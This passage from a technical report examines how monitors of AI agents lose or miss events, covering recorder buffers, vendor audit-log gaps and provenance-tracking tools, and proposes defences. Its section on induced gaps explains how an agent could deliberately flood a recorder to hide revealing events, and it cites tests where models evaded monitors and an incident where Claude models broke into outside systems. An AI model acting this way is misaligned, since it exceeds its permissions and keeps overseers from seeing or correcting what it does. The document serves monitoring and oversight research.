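Even a few hundred events can include the most important one, so eAudit does not always wait for a full batch. It gives each type of system call a weight and sends out the events in a core's cache as soon as their total weight reaches a threshold. By default, a single call that starts a program, changes a user's privileges or kills a process is enough to reach the threshold. Calls that create processes or rename or delete files each count for an eighth of the threshold, and reads and writes count for much less. No event waits in a cache for more than about 16 milliseconds. With these settings, only about three of the most critical events were in memory on average.

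In eAudit, the weights determine how soon an event leaves the cache, but they don't protect it if the shared buffer is full. A recorder can also use priorities to decide which events to lose, by reserving part of the buffer for important types and leaving the remainder for the others. Suppose 180,000 of the 200,000 events a second in the earlier example are reads and writes. If the recorder drops only these, it loses about 28 percent of them but keeps all 20,000 other events, such as program starts, file openings and connections.

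Reserving space for file openings and network connections is usually a good tradeoff when monitoring an agent. The record shows which files a process opened and which addresses it contacted, even if many of the reads and writes in between are missing. It may not show how much data the process sent. The reserved space can also fill up, for example when a build starts thousands of short-lived processes or when someone floods the recorder on purpose.

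A recorder can at least count the events it drops. The probe on each core can number its events and increase a separate counter whenever it fails to write one to the buffer. If the reader receives event 700 and then event 704 from the same core, the gap shows that three are missing and roughly when they occurred. The counter gives the total number dropped even if no later event arrives to reveal the gap. Sekar and colleagues include sequence numbers in eAudit's records, which makes it possible to check for gaps.

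Gaps in the sequence numbers show that events were lost, but not what those events were. If a probe never ran for an event, the event got no number, so its loss leaves no gap. Estimating such losses requires a second source to compare with.

### Collectors that stop

A recorder can lose events under an ordinary load if its reader stops. Microsoft lost security logs from several cloud services this way in September 2024, as Business Insider first reported. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month* reproduces the explanation from Microsoft's preliminary review.

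Microsoft had changed its logging service to remove a limit. The change caused a deadlock when the service told a collector to switch upload addresses twice in quick succession during an upload. The threads that sent the data gradually stopped, each waiting for another to continue. The rest of the collector worked normally and kept saving events to a cache on the local disk. Restarting the collector cleared the deadlock and let it upload the cached events. Where the restart came too late, the cache had filled up and the collector had overwritten the oldest events, which Microsoft describes as "not recoverable".

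In the buffer arithmetic, D had fallen to zero. As with the MySQL backlog, whether a machine's logs arrived late or never depended on how long its cache lasted. The affected logs included records of sign-ins to Entra, Microsoft's identity service. Companies use these records to spot intruders. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024) reports that the bug appeared on 2 September, but that the gaps began between 5 and 14 September, depending on the service, and in some cases lasted until 3 October. The staggered dates would fit the gradual deadlock Microsoft describes.

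Microsoft told customers that the bug had not affected the uptime of any service. Because the collector did not disrupt the services it monitored, nothing outside the logs drew attention to the failure, though this was only part of the reason. Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* reports that Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September, began restarting collectors as a workaround and planned to monitor the collectors' own health. Microsoft later reversed the change and said it had informed all affected customers, but Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, knew of two that had lost data and had not been told, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

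Smaller failures of this kind are common enough to appear in vendors' routine notices. Trend Micro warned customers that a fault in an August build could keep its sensor from starting, even after a reboot. The computer then sends no telemetry, and the sensor doesn't fill in the missing period once it works again. WatchGuard's *2026-01-24* (2026) reports that a background task that delivers Microsoft 365 data stopped working properly for more than two days, which disabled some of the company's detections. In both cases other protection on the same systems kept working, so a customer could easily have believed everything was working.

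Customers sometimes discover a gap before the vendor does. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that, for at least four weeks in August and September 2025, Microsoft's platform for building agents failed to log certain administrative actions, including changes to how agents were shared and how users signed in to them. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October after Datadog reported it, but two of the four event types Datadog had reported then became unreliable again and were still unreliable in March 2026. Load played no apparent part, so a stress test would not have found the fault.

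### Silent failures in an agent runtime

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 such failures over eight weeks in an agent-based personal assistant that Wu has run since March 2026. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs and uses language models from eight providers. In each incident, something failed while every automated check reported success. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. In about 70 percent of cases, a person eventually noticed because the assistant's output looked wrong or did not arrive.

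Several of the incidents disabled the monitoring itself. A watchdog, a script that checks whether other jobs are running, crashed on an invalid character and stayed down for seven days because nothing was checking the watchdog. Another program was supposed to run 827 checks on the system, but for months it looked for the code of 67 of them in the wrong field of a file. It found nothing there, so it ran an empty program each time and counted the check as passed. In a third case, a new job never ran because someone had forgotten to add it to the schedule, and because it never started, it didn't log an error.

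In the 60-day failure, the operating system was blocking a backup. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty output, which the diagnosis recorded as normal. An empty list of events can likewise mean that the agent did nothing or that the recorder could not detect what it did. Wu's tools now capture error messages separately and label blocked operations as blocked.

Wu also has the watchdog update a small file at regular intervals, and an independent job raises an alarm if the file gets too old. Alarms about a broken component go through a channel that still works when the component fails. Before relying on a new check, Wu breaks the system on purpose to see whether the check raises an alarm. One such test set off no alarm, which led to the discovery of the 67 empty checks.

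The figures come from one system, which Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, helped to run. They also investigated and classified the incidents, without independent reviewers. They selected only failures that the automated checks had missed, so the 70 percent is weak evidence of how well such checks work in general. The 60 days is similarly limited because the study cannot include failures that nobody has noticed yet. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place at the time would have fully prevented none of them, but that checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13.

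## Actions the monitor never sees

A recorder can count the events it drops when its buffer is full, but some actions never reach a probe. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a nightly report on a project's open bugs. The agent writes a short script, schedules it with cron (the Linux program that starts jobs at set times), and ends its session. At two in the morning, cron runs the script, which connects to the bug tracker and saves a file. A recorder inside the harness captures neither the connection nor the saved file, because cron runs the script outside the harness.

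The nightly run is a blind spot, meaning its action took a route with no capture point. A larger buffer would not have helped, since no event was sent to it. The drop counter stays at zero, and only a second source, such as the bug tracker's own log, would reveal the gap.

### Scope, content and origin

The recorder in the harness misses the nightly run because the run is outside its scope. A monitor can also miss only part of an action. It may record that the action happened but not its content, or record everything except that an agent took the action.

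*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a specification for systems that control agents and lists what each observation point misses. A gateway misses the tools that the harness runs itself, as well as web requests and database connections that the agent makes directly. Monitoring code inside the harness misses any tool that developers add later without instrumenting it. When a vendor runs the agent on its own servers, the customer doesn't control the network, the code or the machine, and can monitor only what the vendor exposes. Adding another observation point would close each of these gaps, but the customer may not have the right to install one.

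A kernel monitor has the widest scope on a single machine, but its records often lack content. As Errico notes, it records calls such as `connect` and `write`, which don't show whether the agent was sending an email or querying a database. It also can't read encrypted traffic without a way to decrypt it. Records from the harness can lack content too. Claude Code's default settings leave out the text of a command, for example, and a log may show a long script as one call.

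Even when a log records an action, it may not show that an agent caused it. For the nightly report, a plain record of system calls might contain the script's name, the address it contacted and the file it saved. But it would show cron as the parent process, as it would for every other scheduled job on the machine, and nothing would point to the agent. The same problem arises in online services when an agent works under a developer's account. GitHub marks such entries in its audit log with three fields, which show that the actor is an agent, which agent session it was and who started it.

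### Looking only at intervals

A recorder can have the right scope and still miss an action if it checks only periodically. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) measured how often this happens. Their tool has a collector that runs on several operating systems. Instead of using kernel probes, it polls, checking at regular intervals which processes and connections exist.

If a process runs for L milliseconds and the collector polls every T milliseconds, the chance that at least one poll happens while the process is running is L/T, or 1 if L is at least T. Wong and Chen started short-lived processes at random moments, 30 times for each setting, and independently recorded when each one ran.

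| Median lifetime of the process | Polling interval | Expected share seen (L/T) | Share the collector saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 82% | 60% |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 72% | 57% |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 61% | 70% |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 53% | 43% |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 3% | 0% |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 100% |

The collector usually did somewhat worse than the formula predicted, probably because the measured lifetimes include the time it takes to start a process and clean up after it. With only 30 runs per setting, the margins of error are wide. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 60 percent in the first row is 42 to 75 percent.

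Builds and test runs start many small programs. If a build started 100 processes that lasted 16 milliseconds each, a collector that checked for running processes every half second would detect about three of them. The other 97 would not appear in any count of dropped events, because the collector would never have detected them.

A missing process can also lead a reviewer to blame the wrong one. ExecWeave has an optional matcher that links an agent's command to a process only if it finds exactly one candidate. In an artificial test, Wong and Chen removed the true process from the record and left one other that fitted, and the matcher could then link the command to that one. This seemingly cautious rule fails when the record is incomplete because the matcher can't detect that a better candidate is missing.

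### How AgentSight links requests to effects

AgentSight, a tool by Zheng and colleagues, replaces polling with kernel probes and also tries to supply content and origin. It reads the unencrypted model traffic through probes on two functions of the encryption library, `SSL_write` for outgoing text and `SSL_read` for incoming text. For the nightly report, AgentSight captures the model's request to write a script called `report.sh` and schedule it.

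A second group of probes tracks processes. When one process starts another, AgentSight adds the new one to a tree rooted at the agent. It also probes selected system calls, including those that open files, start programs and open connections. A kernel filter passes on only events from the agent and its descendants, so the rest of the machine's activity never enters the buffer.

AgentSight then matches the two streams by lineage, timing and arguments. For example, the shell that writes `report.sh` descends from the agent, it opens the file within half a second of the model's reply, and the file name appears in both the reply and the system call. In the test with the instruction hidden in a web page, this step merged the 521 recorded events into 37. AgentSight sends the result as a log to a second language model, which judges asynchronously whether the actions fit the task.

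The match is weaker when work continues in the background. If an agent starts a ten-minute build and keeps querying its model, some of the build's events will occur just after unrelated replies. Lineage still shows that the events belong to the agent, but it may be unclear which request caused them.

AgentSight records nothing when the nightly job runs at two in the morning. Cron is not a descendant process of the agent, so the filter discards the job's events before matching begins. Even without the filter, neither process lineage nor timing would link the job to the agent. The record shows that the agent scheduled the report, but not whether the job ran or what it contacted.

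### Labels that stay on files

AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues, can follow the nightly report because it also attaches its numeric prompt labels to files. It recognises the developer's prompt by keywords near the start of the message and gives it a number, say 7. When the agent's shell writes `report.sh`, AgentLoupe stores the 7 against the file's inode, the kernel's internal entry for a file. Hours later, cron starts a shell that runs the script. That shell inherits the 7, and so does the connection to the bug tracker.

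However, labels can spread too far. Under the rules Bao and colleagues describe, cron might take on the label 7 when it reads the schedule the agent edited, then pass that label to every job it starts, including jobs a person set up years ago. This is called dependency explosion.

AgentLoupe has several defences against false links. Each independent prompt gets a new number, with a pointer to the old one. An older label can't replace a newer one, and a label from another session can't take over a process, although the record still shows the attempt as a link between the two. Users can also make labels expire or exclude some sources. But any such limit can cut a true link. For example, if labels expired after a week, a monthly job would run without one. Bao and colleagues admit they have not measured false or missed links.

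In the second test, one agent session wrote an instruction into a file that coding agents read when they start, and a later session followed the instruction. The recorder collected 126 raw entries and linked the two sessions through the file. AgentSight could have observed the processes in both sessions, but it had no way to link the sessions.

AgentLoupe also marks some missing content. It captures at most about 128 KiB of each piece of model traffic. If the text is incomplete, the program outside the kernel receives flags named `truncated` and `bytes_lost`, so a reviewer can see that something is missing, but not what. The flags cover only model traffic, and Bao and colleagues describe nothing similar for process, file and connection events.

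### Following files without reading prompts

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks work through files but does not inspect model traffic. Each process or file is either marked or unmarked. A child process inherits its parent's marker, a marked process marks the files it writes, and a process that reads a marked file becomes marked. When a marked child process ends, Agent-Warden also links it to its parent, in case a short-lived helper did the work. This last rule is deliberately broad and links the two even if the parent never used what the child produced.

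Agent-Warden updates a marker only after a read or write succeeds, so a refused attempt creates no link. A renamed file keeps its marker. For the nightly report, the record would show cron's shell reading the agent's script and writing the finished file. It would omit the connection to the bug tracker because Agent-Warden follows only processes and regular files. The marker also would not show which prompt led to the job.

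| For the nightly report | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's prompt | Recorded | Recorded | Not recorded |
| The agent writing the script | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| The later run by cron | Not recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| The connection to the bug tracker | Not recorded | Recorded | Not recorded |
| What ties the later run to the agent | Nothing | The prompt's number on the script | A marker on the script |

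The table's entries are inferred from the published designs, and nobody has run this example through all three tools. Cui and colleagues tested a similar path, in which an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine then read it. Langfuse, which records what instrumented applications report about themselves, did not trace the path past the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole path in all 120 runs, 30 for each of its two versions on each of two machines. Every run used the same scenario, so the runs show that the result is repeatable but are little evidence of how well Agent-Warden would reconstruct other paths.

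Cui and colleagues acknowledge that Agent-Warden doesn't detect some less common ways of reading and writing files on Linux. They also acknowledge that it keeps its markers in memory, so the kernel may discard them when memory runs short, and a restart erases them all. If the machine restarted at midnight, the nightly report would run unmarked. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel memory, and Bao and colleagues describe no way of restoring them after a restart, so it probably has the same weakness.

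### Claims of complete coverage

AgentSight misses some system actions because it probes only selected calls and discards everything outside the agent's process tree. The nightly report is a counterexample to Zheng and colleagues' claim that monitoring from the kernel "ensures no system action from process creation to file I/O goes unobserved". The claim is nearly right about what can be observed from the kernel, since an ordinary program has to go through the kernel to reach a file or the network.

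Bao and colleagues claim of AgentLoupe that "Coverage is complete", because its labels follow contact with files and sockets rather than ancestry. This removes the blind spot they set out to remove. But AgentLoupe passes a label on only when a process starts, runs a program, uses a file or exchanges data through a socket. If the agent had set up the report in an online service that runs jobs on its own servers, the label would have stayed on the developer's machine. AgentLoupe also has to recognise the prompt first. It looks for markers in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a model with a different format might get no number.

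Neither paper reports a loss rate. Zheng and colleagues say that filtering in the kernel lets AgentSight handle a high volume of events "without data loss", but they don't report how many events arrived or were lost. Filtering can't rule out loss, because a large build run by the agent passes the filter and may produce events faster than the reader can process them. The test that Sekar and colleagues used on other recorders would have shown whether this happens. Agent-Warden also sends its records through a buffer, and its evaluation doesn't count received or lost records either.

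### What small overheads show

Both groups measured how much longer a coding agent took with a monitor running. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. Bao and colleagues tested AgentSight as well as their own tool, and ran each task five times with each.

| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
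|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's advertised overhead of less than 3 percent is the average of the first column, and two of its three tasks exceeded it. The task with the highest overhead also differs between the two sets of AgentSight figures, which is unsurprising with so few runs. The 4.9 percent for writing code amounts to 1.1 seconds, which one slow reply from the model could explain. Bao and colleagues say that in their longer tasks, variation in the network and in the number of model replies outweighs the tool's overhead.

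A bigger difficulty is that an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, which a monitor hardly slows. If local work takes up a share f of the task's time and the monitor slows that work by a fraction s, the overhead for the whole task is f × s. A total overhead of 4.5 percent would mean that local work took 90 percent longer if it made up 5 percent of the task, but 5 percent longer if it made up 90 percent. The papers don't give this share for each task, so readers can't calculate how much the monitor slowed the commands themselves.

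Compiling gives a better idea of the overhead because it involves fewer model replies. AgentLoupe added 7.7 percent overhead with labels and none that was measurable without them, so passing the labels on seems to account for nearly all of it. Compiling still isn't a demanding test, since a compiler makes relatively few system calls.

Wong and Chen tested the polling collector without a model, using programs that wrote, read and hashed files and started child processes. Each program did the same work with and without the collector. With it, the shortest program took 409 percent longer, a medium one 85 percent and the longest 62 percent. These times include starting and stopping the collector, which makes up much of the measured time for a program that otherwise finishes in a tenth of a second. The collector added about 2.6 seconds to the longest program's 4.1 seconds. If the same work had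 been part of a two-minute agent session, the collector would have made the session about 2 percent longer.

These figures are for ExecWeave's collector, and kernel probes aren't necessarily as slow. Cui and colleagues also tested without a model, repeating a cycle of process starts, file operations and renames 1,000 times, and measured overheads between 0.2 and 3.5 percent over 90 rounds. This is better evidence of low overhead than a test with a live agent, but only for the narrow range of events that Agent-Warden records.

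The overheads of AgentSight and AgentLoupe are still useful to an operator who needs a monitor that doesn't disturb the agent. They suggest that a person waiting for a coding task would barely notice either tool. But low overhead is not evidence that the record is complete, because a recorder that drops events when its buffer is full avoids delaying the agent, and a probe that nobody installed adds no overhead.

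### Missing entries in product audit logs

Many companies use agents that run partly or wholly on a vendor's systems, and depend on the vendor's audit log. The vendor decides what that log covers, and vendors have often released new agent features before adding logging for them.

Anthropic's Cowork is an agent for general office work. In March 2026, Anthropic told customers in *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which lets companies retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. It advised them not to use Cowork for regulated work if they needed an audit trail. Customers could collect OpenTelemetry data about tool use, but Anthropic said this did not replace an audit log.

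Anthropic has since closed much of this gap. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a test version that returns each session's prompts, replies and tool activity together. The test version left out Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through several other companies' cloud platforms. According to Anthropic's current help page, the Compliance API now captures Cowork sessions. Customers can also test a way to run their own security sensor inside the virtual machine where Cowork executes code on a user's computer. They can't do this for sessions on Anthropic's servers, so they have to rely on what Anthropic records for those sessions.

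Other vendors had similar gaps. OpenAI's browser Atlas, which had a built-in agent, sent nothing to the company's compliance logs. When asked whether customers could collect such logs, OpenAI answered "Not yet". It has since shut the browser down. The audit log for GitHub's coding assistant Copilot covers agent activity on the website but not prompts users send from their own machines. GitHub notes that some companies wrote their own hooks to collect this data. In July 2026, GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced an alternative that sends prompts, responses and tool calls to a company's own logging system once an administrator turns it on.

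Sometimes a log entry exists but the content is stored elsewhere. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents, the audit log identifies each conversation but doesn't include its text, which Microsoft stores separately. An administrator can set the retention period for the text to zero days, which leaves a log entry for a conversation that nobody can read any more. Microsoft also states that some channels people use to reach these agents are not logged.

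In all these cases a customer could learn of the gap from the documentation, but the documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's documents and email, would have misled them. According to Microsoft, an audit record refers to every file, email or other resource that Copilot accessed to answer a request. In 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman found that this wasn't always true. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes accesses with no log entry, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes entries that lacked the name of the file. If the second account is right, the log would have shown that someone used Copilot, but an investigator searching for everyone who had opened a certain file would have missed that person.

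Microsoft fixed the fault on 17 August 2025, according to the AI Incident Database, and reportedly chose not to notify customers. Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix with one request and found the file details in the record. A fix of this kind only improves logs made after it. Nothing in the earlier logs indicates what is missing, so a company that never heard of the fault has no reason to doubt them.

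Researchers at Datadog Security Labs found the administrative events missing from Copilot Studio's log by performing the actions themselves. They created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours for the entries to arrive and compared the log with Microsoft's list of documented events. When one further event did not appear, Microsoft replied that the logging worked as intended and changed the documentation. Datadog also reported that logging had failed again for two of the repaired events, but Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

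## Gaps an agent could cause

An agent can also cause a gap, though it played no part in the missing log entries at Microsoft and the other vendors. Suppose a developer asks an agent to rebuild a large program and run all its tests. The build starts thousands of short processes, the recorder's buffer fills up, and the recorder drops events until the build ends. This is an induced gap, meaning one caused by the watched agent's own behaviour. Here the gap was accidental, since the agent only did what the developer asked.

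Could an agent do the same on purpose? The argument that it could has five premises:

- The agent influences how many events it produces and what form they take.
- An overloaded recorder drops events without regard to their importance.
- The agent can learn or guess that the recorder does this.
- The agent has some reason to make use of it.
- The loss raises no alarm.

A deliberate gap that stays hidden needs all five. The accidental gap in the build doesn't depend on what the agent knows or wants.

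### How much an agent affects the load

Most of an agent's activity on a machine comes from the commands it chooses to run. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured processor and memory use every second while Claude Code worked on software tasks, in 111 runs with one model and 33 with another. The harness alone used a steady 185 MB of memory, approximately. Test runs and installations typically raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, often for only a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory use peaked at 15.4 times its average.

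In 85 percent of one model's runs and 97 percent of the other's, the agent also ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and once 56 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 handed some of its work to sub-agents, while GLM-4.7-Flash did nearly everything through shell commands, so a recorder in the harness would have logged the same tasks quite differently for the two models.

However, the study measured memory and processor time and didn't count events. A program can fill gigabytes of memory with few system calls. On average the agents used only 13 percent of one processor core with Haiku and 8 percent with GLM, far below the loads that Sekar and colleagues used to test recorders. One agent doing ordinary work may never fill a well-designed buffer, but several agents on one machine are more likely to if their bursts coincide. An agent that can write and run its own programs can also produce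 more load than ordinary work does.

### Which events the recorder drops

Many recorders pass all the events on a machine through one collector. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, point out that such a collector treats all events alike, whatever the priority or resource quota of the process that produced them. In their tests, one overloaded process could cause the recorder to lose other processes' events, with up to 90 percent of events dropped. If the recorder did not drop events, the overloaded process could instead slow other programs by up to 59.1 percent on average.

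Nokia's *Simple logger event throttling* describes a commercial logger that also drops events regardless of their source. It sets a limit for each type of event, and above that limit it drops events of that type from any part of the system. It counts the dropped events but keeps no details, so nobody can recover them later.

Because the losses are indiscriminate, an agent can't pick which events disappear, which also limits what it could gain. Even eAudit, which ranks events, doesn't use the ranking to decide which ones to drop. If a recorder drops a quarter of events independently of one another, the chance that it drops all five of a set of revealing events is 0.25^5, or about 0.1 percent. If it drops 90 percent, the chance is 59 percent. Both figures are probably too low, because real losses come in runs while the buffer is full.

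### What the agent knows

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that models sometimes reason about how they will be graded, rewarded or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming. In a separate article, OpenAI writes that metagaming is not harmful in itself but is a prerequisite for evading monitoring.

An agent can know that it is monitored without knowing how a particular recorder behaves under load. It normally gets no message when the recorder drops an event, so it couldn't tell whether a guess about that behavior was right. But much recording software is open source and publicly documented, so a capable model may already know how such software usually works. OpenAI's measurements also cover only the reasoning a model writes out. An operator can keep the recorder's settings and counters where the agent can't read them, but relying on the agent's ignorance would be unwise.

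### Whether the agent has a reason

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors in tests. But the testers had instructed the model to do so, and OpenAI describes its findings as "largely based on adversarial evaluations", so they don't show that the model would evade monitors unasked. The tests are also weak evidence about recorders of system calls, because the concern was mainly with monitors that read the model's reasoning.

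OpenAI estimated how the model would behave in normal use by having it redo the final turn of more than 54,000 past internal coding tasks with simulated tools. Fewer than one in a thousand led to a serious flag, a category that includes disabling monitoring systems. None of the flagged cases appeared to be part of a broader misaligned plan. But this was a simulation, and in almost a tenth of the tasks the model's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test, which makes its good conduct weaker evidence.

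Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they pursued their tasks recklessly and, in some cases, dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no other case as severe.

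These reports give little evidence that current models want to hide their actions. Models that exceeded their limits usually did so to finish the task, and OpenAI likewise attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively. An agent like this might overload a recorder without caring about the resulting gap in the record, but it has no obvious reason to cause one deliberately.

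An attacker could give an agent a reason to hide its actions, for example by planting an instruction in a web page that the agent reads. The hijacked agent could then act on that reason, whatever its training had taught it. OpenAI and the testing company Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks. They estimated an 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27 percent for the model before it. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its defences on the assumption that malicious content will eventually hijack any agent, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

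### Whether anyone notices

A gap is more useful to an attacker if the recorder loses events without reporting the loss. Some recorders do this, including Claude Code's exporter by default. Nokia's logger includes a count of dropped events in a command's output, which helps only if a person or program runs the command.

But losing events without raising an alarm is a design choice, and operators can change it more easily than they can change a model's knowledge or motives. A recorder that numbers its events, as eAudit does, already produces evidence when events are lost, so the operator only has to connect that evidence to an alarm.

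### Accidental and deliberate gaps look alike

A build that overloaded the buffer by accident would leave the same traces as a deliberate overload: a full buffer, a higher drop counter and missing sequence numbers. Comparing the session with earlier ones may not help much, because agents vary so widely that an unusually heavy load is weak evidence of intent. When Zheng and colleagues gave an agent the same task three times, the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three entirely different solutions.

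The operator can protect the record without knowing whether an agent caused a gap on purpose. Preventing the overload, or making it visible, helps against both deliberate and accidental gaps, while training a model to respect monitoring helps mainly against deliberate ones.

Motive matters when the operator uses the surviving events to estimate what is missing. If the overload was accidental, the missing events probably resemble others from the same busy period. But an agent that caused the overload deliberately may have hidden exactly the events the reviewer needed, in which case an estimate based on the surviving events would be too low.

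### Making each process handle its own events

Linux can cap the processor time and memory used by a group of processes, called a control group or cgroup. Capping the agent's group doesn't fully contain an overload, because a central collector runs outside that group. An agent within its cap can still produce so many events that the collector takes processor time from other programs or drops their events.

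Jiang and colleagues tested two simpler remedies. They first gave existing recorders the largest buffers the machines could support, but the recorders still dropped events on machines with many cores. Enlarging one recorder's buffer also cut the rate at which programs could produce events by 35 percent. They then tried an algorithm that removes redundant events. It removed more than 70 percent of events but could process only about 2,000 events a second on each core, so programs had to wait for it.

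Their own recorder, NoDrop, gives the work of handling events to the thread that produced them. A thread is a sequence of instructions that the kernel schedules, and a process can have several. For each system call, NoDrop works as follows:

1. A thread makes a system call, and control passes to the kernel.
2. The kernel carries out the call.
3. NoDrop's kernel module writes a record of it into a buffer that belongs to that thread alone.
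4. If the buffer has room left, the thread continues.
5. If the buffer is full, or the thread is about to exit, NoDrop pauses the thread and starts a small piece of code called the consumer, which it has loaded into the program's own memory.
6. The consumer processes the records, for example by writing them to a file. It uses the processor time allotted to the paused thread.
7. The consumer finishes, and the thread resumes.

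A noisy thread can't produce events faster than NoDrop records them, because it produces no new events while the consumer empties the buffer. Other threads have their own buffers and processor time, so a noisy process mainly slows itself. NoDrop dropped no events on any of the eight hardware configurations that Jiang and colleagues tested. When one process overloaded the machine with events, three other programs ran 4.0 percent slower on average.

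NoDrop's overhead averaged 6.58 percent across all the programs tested, but it varied a lot between them. The table shows how much longer some programs took with a recorder than without one, on physical machines and without an overload. Sysdig, which has a central collector, is the recorder used for comparison.

| Program | NoDrop, 1 core | Sysdig, 1 core | NoDrop, 32 cores | Sysdig, 32 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
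| Nginx, a web server | 11.4% | 37.6% | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| Redis, a database | 8.7% | 21.0% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| Postmark, the mail server test | 30.6% | 95.8% | 20.7% | 13.5% |
| 7-ZIP, a compression program | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

On one core, NoDrop avoids the overhead of switching between the program and a separate collector. On 32 cores, its design is a disadvantage with postmark, which uses a single thread. Sysdig's collector can run on an otherwise idle core, while NoDrop has to interrupt postmark.

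NoDrop therefore breaks the rule that a monitor must never make the agent wait, because it delays the thread that produced the events. It follows a narrower rule, that recording one process must not slow another. This may be good enough for an operator who runs agents beside a company's web server, since the web server is what the operator most needs to protect. If an agent has the machine to itself, the narrower rule doesn't help, because there is no other workload to protect. NoDrop then blocks the agent as auditd does, though it is apparently much faster.

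One service may also run many agents on shared threads, in which case one agent's events could delay another agent. A paused thread resumes only when the consumer has finished, so if the log disk stopped responding, the thread would presumably stop too. Jiang and colleagues assume that storage and transmission are reliable.

NoDrop's record can also be incomplete in content, because it cuts off parameter values after 80 bytes.

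### Quotas and reserved room

An operator who can't accept any waiting can still decide whose events the recorder drops. In the earlier example, 200,000 events arrive each second and the reader removes 150,000. Suppose nine quiet agents produce 5,000 events a second each and one busy agent produces 155,000. If the recorder drops events regardless of which agent produced them, every agent loses a quarter of its record. If it guarantees each agent a tenth of the reader's capacity, or 15,000 events a second, and lends unused capacity to agents that need it, only the busy agent loses events.

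| | Events per second | Lost without guarantees | Lost with guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each quiet agent | 5,000 | 1,250 (25%) | 0 |
| The busy agent | 155,000 | 38,750 (25%) | 50,000 (32%) |

The total loss is the same, but nine records are now complete. The operator could also make the busy agent wait instead of dropping its events. Its build would then take about 48 percent longer, and the recorder would lose no events.

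Jiang and colleagues note that even if each agent were guaranteed its own buffer, the processes would still compete for the collector's processor time, so the collector also has to divide its time among the agents.

Tetragon, an open-source recorder, has a simpler quota. Tetragon's *Event throttling* describes an option, off by default, that limits each control group's event rate, for example to 1,000 events a second. When a group exceeds the limit, Tetragon stops passing on its events and sends a notice that throttling has started. It sends another notice once the rate has stayed under the limit for five seconds. Throttling protects the other groups but creates a gap in the busy group's record. The limit applies separately on each processor core and covers only some event types, including process starts and exits.

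A good threshold is hard to choose when an agent's load changes so much from one minute to the next. Separate limits for each command could help. AgentCgroup, the system that Zheng and colleagues built after their measurements, puts each shell command in its own temporary control group, so it can slow or freeze one command without killing the agent. They designed it for memory and processor time, but an event quota on the same groups could limit a noisy test run without affecting the record of the next command.

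AgentCgroup also lets an agent announce that a command will need a lot of memory. An operator could use such announcements to prepare for a large build, but they can't prove that the agent ran the build honestly.

A quota keeps one agent's events from crowding out another's, but an agent's reads and writes can still crowd out the records of its own connections. Reserving space for important types of event, such as connections, prevents this. Quotas and reservations work best together, because the reserved space can fill up too.

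### Recording out of the agent's reach

Quotas are of little use if the agent can change them or stop the recorder. The capture point, the settings and the stored records should therefore be outside the agent's privileges. Tetragon's developers place its hooks deep in the kernel, where ordinary programs can't alter the data Tetragon reads. NoDrop is weaker because its consumer runs with raised privileges inside the memory of the program it records. Jiang and colleagues protect the consumer with a random address, separate memory and a processor feature that locks that memory while the program's own code runs. They acknowledge, however, that a malicious process might try to compromise the consumer.

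Lu and colleagues designed ClawLess on the assumption that the agent itself may be an adversary. The system runs the agent on a second, smaller kernel, an ordinary program that sits between the agent and Linux. BPF programs, the kind that kernel recorders use, intercept the agent's system calls and check them against a policy. Under that policy, a script the agent downloads can never have more permissions than the agent, and the agent can never have more than the monitor.

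This makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the monitor, but it doesn't keep the monitor from falling behind. Lu and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with work, from the threats they address, and they report no measurements of the design's performance under load. An operator would also need a quota or a blocking recorder.

### Treating loss as an alarm

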